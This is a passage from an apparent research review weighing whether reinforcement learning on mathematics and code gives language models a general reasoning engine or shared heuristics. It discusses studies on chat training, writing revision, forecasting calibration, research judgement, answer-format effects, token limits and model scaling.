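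More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval. Switching to the reward model but keeping the mathematics prompts raised the AlpacaEval score only from 29.9 to 34.3 per cent. The reward model probably has little basis for ranking one correct solution to a competition problem above another.

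The gap between chat training and mathematics training remained under several checks. Chat training produces longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 440 after training with a verifier. But when Arena-Hard was adjusted for length and formatting, chat training still led mathematics training by 77.0 to 62.8. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower AlpacaEval scores but still ranked chat training (21.9 per cent) above mathematics training (8.9). Training with two smaller reward models gave AlpacaEval scores of about 54 per cent, still far above any verifier run. On Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while chat training raised it to 63.6. Repeating one run with a different random seed changed no score by more than 2.1 points, except on one science test, where the score changed by 4.0.

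These checks don't make the judges neutral. All three reward models were trained on the same collection of preferences, and the judges are language models that may favor the same kinds of answers. Chat training therefore optimizes for something fairly close to what the test measures.

### How much of the gain is reasoning

Training only on mathematics raised the base model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. The base model had never been trained to behave as an assistant, and on Arena-Hard 25.6 per cent of its responses ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. After the mathematics training, only 3.2 per cent did. Learning to finish an answer and stop would win many comparisons without any improvement in judgement, so the rise in score may overstate the transfer.

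The run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained for conversation, supports this. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Llama also gained only three points on MATH500, so, as with Gemma, it may have had little new reasoning ability to transfer. Even so, most of Qwen's first 25 points probably came from learning the form of a reply.

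The error analysis does not settle whether training improved reasoning. Another model sorted the wrong answers on MATH500, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of problems to 19.6 after mathematics training and 20.0 after chat training. Correct but badly formatted answers never exceeded 1.8 per cent. But Yin and colleagues counted degenerate responses, such as a phrase repeated nine times or a bare restatement of the problem, as reasoning errors. The error rate could therefore fall just because a model stopped producing such responses.

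The speed of the gains suggests that training was bringing out ability the base model already had. With only 1,000 chat prompts, MATH500 rose to 76.4 and code to 83.5, which is as high as code ever got with 5,000. Perhaps forty of those prompts were about mathematics and none came with a correct answer, so they can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. The reward model may favour correct reasoning, which would help to explain the gain, but a score for a whole response still provides very little instruction. Transfer from chat to mathematics counts against the view that gains depend only on similarity between training and test tasks. But if the ability was there beforehand, the transfer isn't good evidence that training builds a general reasoning engine either.

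Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, kept rising with more chat prompts, from 34.8 per cent with 1,000 to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000 (the larger sets also meant more training steps). With mathematics training, they reached 27.2 per cent after five passes through the data and only 29.9 after fifteen. This plateau suggests that open-ended quality needs its own reward, as we would expect if models rely on shared heuristics. The evidence would be stronger if mathematical ability had kept rising strongly, but MATH500 scores rose by only 1.4 points over the same ten passes.

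The order of training also matters. Training on mathematics and then chat gave the best MATH500 score of any 4B run, 83.2, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for chat alone. Chat followed by mathematics scored 52.2 on AlpacaEval. If mathematics training had built a skill that also helps in conversation, the models trained on both should have beaten the one trained only on chat. On Arena-Hard, all three scored within a point of each other, so the extra mathematics made no noticeable difference there.

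None of this rules out the possibility that the mathematics-trained model could meet the judge's criteria but was answering to different ones. A simple test would be to describe the judge's criteria in the prompt for both the mathematics-trained and the chat-trained model. If the gap between them mostly closed, that explanation would be correct. If the gap remained, the mathematics-trained model probably couldn't meet the criteria, or at least couldn't do so on request.

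### Long reasoning in open-ended writing

Yin and colleagues' models answered without a separate stage of long reasoning, and their responses to mathematics problems were only about 500 tokens long. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length. Switching on long reasoning in Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without it, raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 20.9 to 67.3, but its score on WritingBench, a test of practical and creative writing, rose only from 71.2 to 71.8. Two other comparisons showed similarly small gains in writing. GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench, so there was room for improvement.

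The models also reasoned differently in the two domains. In mathematics, they often verified answers and backtracked, which helped. In writing, they mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked a draft, even though drafts contain plain mistakes, such as leaving out an item the user asked for or contradicting the supplied material. The lack of a clear aim can't explain why models don't check for these mistakes, because the user has stated the aim.

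Liu and colleagues then directly trained Qwen3-8B to revise its drafts. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples in which the model finds and repairs a fault in its draft raised its WritingBench score to 80.7, and reinforcement learning that also rewarded useful revisions raised it to 83.8. But training the model to imitate a larger reasoning model, without those examples, had already raised the score to 78.8, so learning to revise accounts for perhaps two of the nine points gained in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues classified about 30 per cent of the revisions that helped on WritingBench as fixing errors or unmet requirements, and the rest as general polish.

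This slightly favours shared heuristics, because a habit that helped the models in mathematics would also have been useful in writing, but writing tasks didn't trigger it.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found another unused ability in models. They had Qwen3 models write several stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. The researchers then used a frozen copy of the 4B model as the judge for its own training, adding one criterion at a time. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. Training against a fixed list of criteria worked less well, because the reward kept rising while the stories stopped improving.

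This gives some support to the idea of a general reasoning engine, since the model had learned more about good writing than its stories showed. But a general planner that can tell a better draft from a worse one could write two and keep the better one whenever it is asked for a good story. The model needed a reward for writing before its first attempts reflected what it had learned.

### Forecasting, where later events give the score

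Forecasting removes most of the doubt about the model's aim, because a researcher can ask for a probability, explain how it will be scored, and score it once the outcome is known. Unlike a forecasting score, the training reward for mathematics is usually the same for a correct answer whether the model was certain or guessing.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used a score that depends on confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is

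p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60 per cent confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. If the reward depended on correctness alone, the average would be 0.6 in both cases, so the reward would not discourage overconfidence.

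The researchers had language models turn news articles into questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They took Qwen3 models that had already learned long reasoning, trained them on about 52,000 questions about events up to April 2025, and tested them on later events. Rewarding accuracy alone worsened calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes. The final reward combined accuracy with the score above, and with it an eight-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones. Direct training therefore added a lot of forecasting skill that reasoning training had not, and one part of that skill, calibration, also improved on other benchmarks.

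*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that, after training on forecasts, a language model used an explicit forecasting model in 96 per cent of its answers, up from 25 per cent, and started from base rates much more often, without being prompted to. These are ordinary habits of good forecasters, and mathematics problems seldom reward them.

Evidence about whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. *System1-Arena* (2026) measured *Brier scores*, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes (lower is better). Allowing Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy across 13 domains from 70.2 to 75.6 per cent, but worsened its Brier score from 0.391 to 0.430. Forecasting was the hardest domain for 25 of the 29 models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15 models and found that training to reason increases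 self-correction and admissions of uncertainty, but not several behaviours more closely associated with correct answers. Well-calibrated confidence is among the strongest signs of a correct answer. By contrast, in *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events, GPT 5.5's forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated with more reasoning, until the benefit levelled off. The model used many of the extra tokens to choose a probability.

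Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, report a much starker failure. GPT-5.4 was right 79 per cent of the time when asked which of four possible routes to a scientific advance worked, but only 49 per cent of the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date. Always answering "no" to the second kind of question would have done better. These figures are weaker evidence about forecasting than they appear, because GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50 per cent on the second kind of question when the advances came before its knowledge cutoff and it might have read about them. Many of the false statements were altered versions of a published finding, and telling a narrow claim from an altered version of it may be close to guesswork for anyone.

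Tasks that require weighing evidence allow a cleaner comparison. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times in four, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 from answering "50 per cent" every time. Their probabilities were too low for the benchmark. Such doubt might be reasonable elsewhere, since far fewer than half of such hypotheses may be true, but telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

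Direct training brought a much smaller Qwen model to a Brier score of 0.177. When Igoe and colleagues trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the model kept its calibration but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Both views can explain this, since calibration could be a habit that is useful in many areas, while telling which hypotheses are true could depend on knowledge of each area.

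The best AI forecasters have become very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single exercise in 2024. But a live contest had a similar result. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance, after leading by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

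Better general reasoning may partly explain this, but ForecastBench entries may use search tools, fine-tuning and combinations of several models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leaders as mostly specialised systems, with general models about six months behind. Developers of the general models don't disclose whether training included forecasting questions, which Chandak and colleagues showed are easy to make from old news. A more useful experiment would be to train a base model on mathematics alone and then score its forecasts, with the relevant articles supplied and the scoring rule in the prompt, but none of these studies did that.

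### Research judgement

Choosing which experiment to run next takes judgement that people find hard to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement on eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

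The main measure is a multiplier that shows how much computing time a model saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores, ignoring time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

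This is strong performance on something that looks like judgement, but it doesn't show transfer from mathematics and code, because the developers don't disclose their training data. If Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on many automatically scored research tasks, TasteVal measures skill at a familiar kind of work, whereas otherwise the result would be striking evidence for something general. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest only that labs may not yet be training for this skill directly. Keeping the eight tasks secret prevents models from memorising them but doesn't rule out practice on similar ones.

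TasteVal is also checkable by design, because after each experiment the model can see a score that closely tracks the one that counts. On four tasks, the researchers hid the score and how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human baseline came from people who could see the score. Still, the multiplier would be expected to fall by roughly half if a good part of the skill lies in improving a score the model can see.

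None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained an invented component; they only tuned, combined or modified known methods. None of the human submissions contained one either, so this is weak evidence against the models. A clearer weakness is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts measured the noise first and ignored improvements smaller than it.

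Models judging research proposals have no score to look at. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI-safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 were close to chance, even though Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts at choosing experiments when it could see a score.

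Shared heuristics would predict that contrast, but it doesn't rule out a general reasoning engine, because the labels record what researchers prefer and nobody has run the projects to see which ones succeed. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. The higher figure comes from keeping only the pairs where they were confident and rated the two proposals far apart. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. Models could easily pick up that tendency from problems where answering the question is all that matters, although no one has traced it to training.

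In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators argued that if training towards one hard-to-check benchmark transferred very well to others, models would probably already be much better at such tasks. This is a reasonable inference about the past, but it assumes that developers have been trying to train models this way.

Predicting which research idea will work doesn't depend on taste, because experiments settle the answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), switching on reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy by about five percentage points. On a separate test set, Qwen3 scored 20 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent after being trained to answer without reasoning. The untrained model's score is so low that it probably often failed to give a usable answer, in which case the gap overstates how much judgement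 it lacked. Still, as in biology, training on the task improved accuracy far more than extra reasoning did.

Computer-checked proofs by frontier models barely help distinguish the two views, however famous the theorem. A proof checker verifies every step, so it supplies the kind of reward that should produce great skill under either view, and a model that finds a hard proof has succeeded at the sort of task it trained on. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Mathematicians also decide which conjectures deserve years of work and which definitions will be useful to others, and no proof checker can score those choices. If a model trained only on checkable proofs became good at such choices, that would be much better evidence for a general reasoning engine.

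## Whether gains survive a change of answer format or length

Some of the gains described so far may come partly from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. One way to test this is to change the format and measure how much of the gain remains.

Suppose training has taught a model to work out that five guests can sit round a table in 24 orders. If the model uses a general reasoning engine, it should still get the answer when the question is about campers round a fire, when the question is written with Roman numerals, or when the reply has to be an email to the caterer instead of a number in a box. If it uses a set of shared heuristics, some of them may depend on the layout of a competition problem or on the long written trace that training rewarded, in which case part of the gain should disappear when the format or length changes.

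Limiting the length of a model's response is a much poorer test than changing the answer's format. A reasoning model works through problems in writing, so even a general reasoning engine would need room to write. If the model's score falls when it has to stop after 500 tokens, that result is about equally likely whether it uses a general engine or shared heuristics.

### Three parts of a gain

Three things can contribute to a trained model's higher score on a new task. The model may have learned the *answer template*, the layout in which the grading program looks for the answer. It may write more tokens before answering. It may also reason better, which is where the two hypotheses differ. A researcher can separate these contributions by testing the base model three times and the trained model once on the same questions.

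| Model | Answer template | Tokens used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not taught | Its usual number | 40 |
| Base | Taught | Its usual number | 52 |
| Base | Taught | As many as the trained model uses | 58 |
| Trained | Taught | Its usual number | 66 |

Of the 26 points gained, 12 come from the template, 6 from extra tokens and 8 from better reasoning. The template has to come first, because extra tokens can't help if the grading program never finds the answer. Rewarding the base model for formatting alone, as suggested earlier for a control model, would teach it the template.

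Matching the tokens is harder, because even if both models have a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model may stop after 1,000. The researcher can make it continue whenever it would stop, or have it make several attempts and take the most common answer, and should use whichever works better. The last 8 points then include any skill at using the extra tokens well.

No experiment in the earlier sections included all four tests, though Yin and colleagues adjusted one of their conversation scores for length and formatting. Huan and colleagues' base model scored implausibly low on ACPBench, which shows how much a missing template might matter.

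### Learning to find counterexamples

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built 4,707 false statements by removing conditions from undergraduate theorems. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is prime and even. Each statement has a program that checks proposed counterexamples. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,500 more statements, and tested it on ordinary mathematics. The scores are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over four runs.

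| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83 | 82 | 88 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| MMLU (college mathematics) | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 52-point rise on MATH-500, 42 points came with imitation. Zouak and colleagues explain that the model started at 13 largely because it ignored the answer template, which it then learned through imitation.

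The model was capable of more than 13 per cent. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, with long thinking switched off and up to 8,192 tokens per answer. It scored 83.9, well above the 65 that Zouak and colleagues' model reached after training.

Running out of tokens may have mattered as much as the template. On another of Zouak and colleagues' tests, the untrained model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62 per cent of the questions. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning. If a similar limit applied to MATH-500, a score of 13 would be unsurprising, because a larger Qwen model scores only 18 per cent there when its thinking and answer must fit within 1,024 tokens. Imitation would then have helped partly by teaching the model to be brief.

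The remaining gain from reinforcement learning is clearest on GSM8K, where the untrained model already used the template. Imitation added nothing there, and reinforcement learning brought the score to five points above the starting level. That is probably a real improvement, though some of it could come from finishing more answers. It does almost nothing to distinguish the two hypotheses, because under both, practice at one kind of mathematics should help with another.

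Zouak and colleagues also tested answer format directly by giving the models 347 *true* theorems in two ways. In one, the models were asked whether the theorem was true or false. The other used the layout from training, where the correct response was NONE, meaning that no counterexample exists. A version of the model that had received partial credit in training for counterexamples meeting some of the conditions recognised 71 per cent of the theorems when asked directly, but only 33 per cent in the training layout.

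This moderately favours shared heuristics. The model could often identify a theorem as true, but the familiar layout triggered a habit of producing a counterexample anyway. A defender of the engine view could reply that the layout changed the model's goal but not its skill, because every training statement was false and the reward penalised answering NONE. A second version, rewarded only for valid counterexamples and not penalised for NONE, gives that reply some support. It scored 75 and 66 per cent, so the gap mostly closed.

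Whether training appears to raise or lower the score can depend on how the scoring program extracts answers. Zouak and colleagues' original program took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in a response, including unfinished reasoning. In the training layout, it gave the untrained model 86 per cent and the second trained version 69, a drop of 17 points. Under a strict rule that requires a stated answer, the same responses score 27 and 65, so training more than doubles the score. The strict rule is better because all the theorems were true, so the original program counted a stray "true" as a correct answer. However, the strict rule also marks the untrained model wrong whenever it ran out of room to finish its answer.

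### Logic problems with invented words

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic problems made of meaningless words, such as "Alice is abcde" and "If Alice is abcde, then Alice is bcdef". The model had to pick which of four statements followed from the facts. The simplest problems used only if-then rules, and more complex ones added "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to anyone.

Training on logic proofs raised the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4 per cent to as much as 60.1, and richer logic transferred better. When the proofs were about equally deep, training on if-then rules added 0.5 points and training on the richest logic added 8.1. The richest logic took many more training steps to learn at that depth, so Wang and colleagues also compared models after about 100 training steps each. If-then rules then added 2.3 points and the richest logic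 6.3. The if-then proofs in this comparison were far deeper, up to 96 proof steps against 8, so the advantage of richer logic doesn't come from longer chains of deduction.

Format was well controlled. Questions for every kind of logic used the same layout and answer markers, while the mathematics tests required a boxed answer instead. The benchmark score of a control model rewarded only for using the right markers fell by 0.03 points, so the template accounts for essentially none of the gain.

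All the models had the same limit of 8,192 tokens, but their answers differed in length. During training on the richest logic, the average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while answers from the format-only control shrank to about 900. Training on richer logic tended to produce longer answers, so the extra tokens could explain some of its advantage. No test had the untrained model write answers of 5,600 tokens.

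Their other results allow a rough check on whether length alone explains the gain. On the 2024 AIME, the best trained model averaged 43.8 per cent per attempt, while the untrained model solved only 40 per cent of the questions at least once in eight attempts. Eight short attempts use more tokens than one long one, so length alone looks like a poor explanation on this test. But the test has only 30 questions, and on the other seven benchmarks the untrained model solved more in eight attempts than the trained model did in one.

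One problem shows what the extra length can contain. The task is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. Both models turn the equation into a quadratic. The untrained model counts the values of k for which the quadratic has a single root, gets 0 and 8, and answers 2. The trained model excludes k = 0 and also counts cases where the quadratic has two roots but one makes a logarithm undefined. This happens for every negative k, so with k = 8 the answer is 500 + 1 = 501. The trained model got this right in seven attempts out of eight and the untrained model in none. Wang and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such improvements are.

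The study's results modestly favour a general reasoning engine over shared heuristics, perhaps by a factor of two, because habits tied to surface layout should not carry over from sentences about Alice being abcde to logarithm problems with boxed answers. But the transfer could come from habits such as splitting a problem into cases and checking each one, and Wang and colleagues reported it only for Qwen models.

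In the same study, a copy trained to imitate correct written proofs reached 97 per cent on the logic problems, but its benchmark average fell by 25 points. In a sample of correct answers, the copy's contained about 7 facts each, compared with about 50 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the benchmark drop may be another effect of length, caused by the copy learning to answer briefly.

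### The same problem in an unfamiliar form

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved every problem in Python. The highest score in the strange languages was 11 per cent, even with full documentation in the prompt and the chance to see errors and try again.

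That is weaker evidence against an engine than it looks, because Brainfuck changes more than the notation. Multiplying two numbers takes one symbol in Python and nested loops in Brainfuck, so the model has a harder problem to solve. With the milder changes tested in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, models wrote some correct code from documentation and a few examples, though far less than in common languages.

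A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), overturned the headline result. It tested six models on four of the languages and let them edit files and run code. Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, reports scores ranging from 99.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 86.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 down to 11.3 for Kimi K2.5. According to Vaughan's *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), the leading agents wrote Python programs to generate the code in these languages instead of writing it directly.

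A general planner should turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, but a model whose strongest habit is writing Python would do the same. Together, the two experiments barely favour either view. They also can't show whether a *gain* survived, because neither compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would give both the base model and the trained one Python with its keywords replaced by nonsense words, which changes only the notation.

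*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems with altered rules. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so 3 × 0 − 2 means 3 × (0 − 2), or −6. The model used the usual order and got −2. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.8 per cent on normal problems and 41.2 per cent on altered ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 and 36.0 per cent.

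Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorised. The result does suggest that these models rely on familiar rules, but it is only weak evidence for shared heuristics because it shows very little about what reinforcement learning added. There is no score for the untrained models on the altered problems, and the larger one might have scored 30 or 50. Training had also raised the larger model's score on the standard MATH test by only about 5 points, from 68.8 to 74.0, so most of the 34-point drop must have come from something other than losing that gain.

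Another of their experiments includes the missing baseline. They trained on 2,000 problems that a text-analysis program judged to be close in meaning, then tested on five groups of 80 problems increasingly distant from the training set. The larger model's gains over its untrained version were 7.3, 6.5, 5.0, 1.3 and −2.5 points. The smaller model's gains fell in the same order, from 2.3 to −3.8. This decline is moderate evidence for shared heuristics, because it appeared in both models and the program measured distance without using the scores. However, the distances reflect both topic and wording, and the groups may differ in how much reasoning they need.

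Changing the difficulty gave a less useful result, which does little to support either hypothesis. Chen and colleagues trained separate models on five levels of problem. On the hardest level, the smaller model scored 22.5 per cent before training, 32.5 after training on the easiest level, and 47.5 after training on the hardest. Chen and colleagues emphasise how low the 32.5 is, but it is still higher than the untrained score, so easy practice seems to have helped with hard problems. However, each level appears to have had about 40 test questions, so that improvement amounts to about four questions, and Chen and colleagues used the same test to pick the best version of each model. The larger model barely changed.

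### Token limits and missing traces

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how badly a tight limit can mislead. On GSM8K, with 512 tokens for everything, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 per cent with long thinking switched off and 56.9 with it switched on. They split the second score into finished and unfinished reasoning:

accuracy = F × A + (1 − F) × U

The model finished within the limit in 37.4 per cent of its answers (F), and 99.0 per cent of those were right (A). When the limit cut it off, it was right 31.8 per cent of the time (U). Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318, or 56.9 per cent.

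The finished cases were probably the easier questions, so 99 per cent overstates how well the thinking mode performs. Still, most of the loss came from answers that the limit cut off. Both hypotheses predict this, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 18.4 per cent with thinking at the same limit because it wrote more, so a fixed limit can also make a more capable model look like a worse reasoner.

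Nie and colleagues found that unfinished reasoning is still useful. When a model reached its thinking limit before finishing, they gave the partial trace back to the same model and asked it to answer without further thinking. On MATH-500, with up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, this method scored 74.0 per cent, compared with 71.0 when thinking and answer shared a single limit of that size. Comparisons of a base model with a trained one at a fixed length should also give the answer its own token limit.

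Long thinking can also fail to help when the model has plenty of room to write. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters. In one comparison, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking, and on four tasks that Gemma4-31B had nearly mastered, thinking made no difference. A habit of writing long traces where they don't help would explain this, but so would tasks that are too easy to show any improvement.

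These models had been trained to answer both with and without thinking, so good results without thinking don't show that a skill learned with a reasoning trace remains when the trace is removed. Testing that requires a model such as QwQ-32B, which learned to answer only after long reasoning. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method from Ma and colleagues that fills the reasoning section with one sentence saying that thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to its reply. Ma and colleagues found that reasoning models remained effective with this method and could outperform their usual mode when both had the same number of tokens.

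This slightly favours a general engine, because a skill tied to the familiar trace should have suffered more. The evidence is only slight because the model can still do much of its reasoning by writing out steps in the reply. Some of the surviving skill presumably also comes from pretraining. To find out how much of the *gain* survives, researchers would have to give the base model the same opening sentence and number of tokens.

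## Whether transfer grows with model size

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and some used models a tenth of that size. A defender of the engine view can argue that a general reasoning engine appears only in larger models. Researchers can test this by training several sizes of the same model in the same way.

Training on mathematics should help larger models more in other subjects whether they reason with a general procedure or shared habits, so seeing larger gains is weak evidence for either view. Larger models could gain more because they find a general procedure more readily or because they have a larger store of habits. Suppose a small model has learned to substitute an answer back into an equation, and a large one has also learned to reread a contract and re-add a restaurant bill. If the large model represents all three as kinds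 of checking, rewarding the first will make the other two more likely. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, the large model's features would represent more abstract similarities, so more problems would share features.

Larger models often gain more inside the training domain too. A better measure is the *transfer ratio*:

transfer ratio = gain outside the training domain / gain inside it

If models have a general reasoning engine, this ratio should rise with size, even for tasks that look nothing like the training problems. If they rely on shared heuristics, it may rise for similar tasks but should stay near zero for distant ones. The engine prediction also assumes that larger models are more likely to learn general procedures. Vendrov's point that networks have spare parameters suggests the opposite, because a larger network has more room for specialised tricks.

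### How starting scores distort the ratio

The formula given earlier for a general engine was gain = fraction of reasoning errors removed × share of errors due to reasoning × error rate. If training removes the same fraction of reasoning errors everywhere, that fraction cancels out of the ratio:

ratio = (share outside × error rate outside) / (share inside × error rate inside)

Even for a general engine, the ratio depends on how many errors the model made before training. In this invented example, reasoning errors account for 90 per cent of the errors in mathematics and 50 per cent of those elsewhere, and training removes 30 per cent of reasoning errors at both model sizes.

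| Model | Error rate in mathematics | Error rate elsewhere | Gain in mathematics | Gain elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 70 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 0.65 |
| Large | 20 | 50 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.39 |

The ratio doubles even though the engine is equally general in both models, because the large model was already near the maximum score in mathematics and had little left to gain there.

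Weak base scores can distort the ratio even more. If the large model was also losing 10 points outside the domain because it ignored the answer template, and training fixed this, the ratio would rise to 3.2. The ratio is meaningless if the gain inside the domain is close to zero or negative.

A fairer version divides each gain by the reasoning errors there were to remove. For a perfectly general engine, this corrected ratio is 1 at every model size. One of the studies below reports the share of errors due to reasoning on a mathematics test, but none reports it for other subjects, so their results aren't enough to calculate the corrected ratio properly.

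### Programming tasks that the model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks that the models wrote themselves. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits example inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks every answer.

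The reward for proposing a task is meant to discourage trivial and hopeless tasks. It is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve the task, or 0 if they all fail. A task that the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75.

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and tested them on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The scores are percentages, and the last column averages the gains in the two subjects.

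| Parameters | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |

These tests count as out-of-domain because people wrote the problems. The in-domain tests require the model to give a program's input or output, as in training. On those, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps while the two larger models kept improving, so in-domain gains also seem to have grown with size. Zhao and colleagues show those gains only as curves, so the ratio of out-of-domain to in-domain gains is uncertain.

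A rough substitute is to treat code as the nearer subject and mathematics as the more distant one. The gain in mathematics was 2.1, 3.0 and 6.3 times the gain in code at the three model sizes. This is the clearest rise with size in any of these studies, and a general reasoning engine would explain it.

There are reasons to doubt it, though. The 14-billion-parameter model started out worse at mathematics than the 7-billion one, which suggests that it was failing to present its answers properly. If it had started at 27.8 per cent, it would have gained no more in mathematics than the 7-billion model did. That starting score is plausible, since the general-purpose version of the 7-billion model gets 27.5 per cent. The training also taught format directly, with a reward of −1 for a badly formatted answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format.

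Each model also trained on problems it wrote itself, so a larger model may have gained more partly because it wrote better training problems. Model family mattered about as much as size. The same method raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points, about a third of the gain for the Qwen model of similar size.

### A measured loss of 23 points

Hu and colleagues included the same three trained models in their comparison of 18 released models. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 30.12 points inside its training domain and lost 23.31 points outside it. They cite this as evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes weak transfer, since this model had trained on almost no outside data.

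Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definition of "outside":

| Type of test | Zhao and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's input or output | Inside | Not separately tested |
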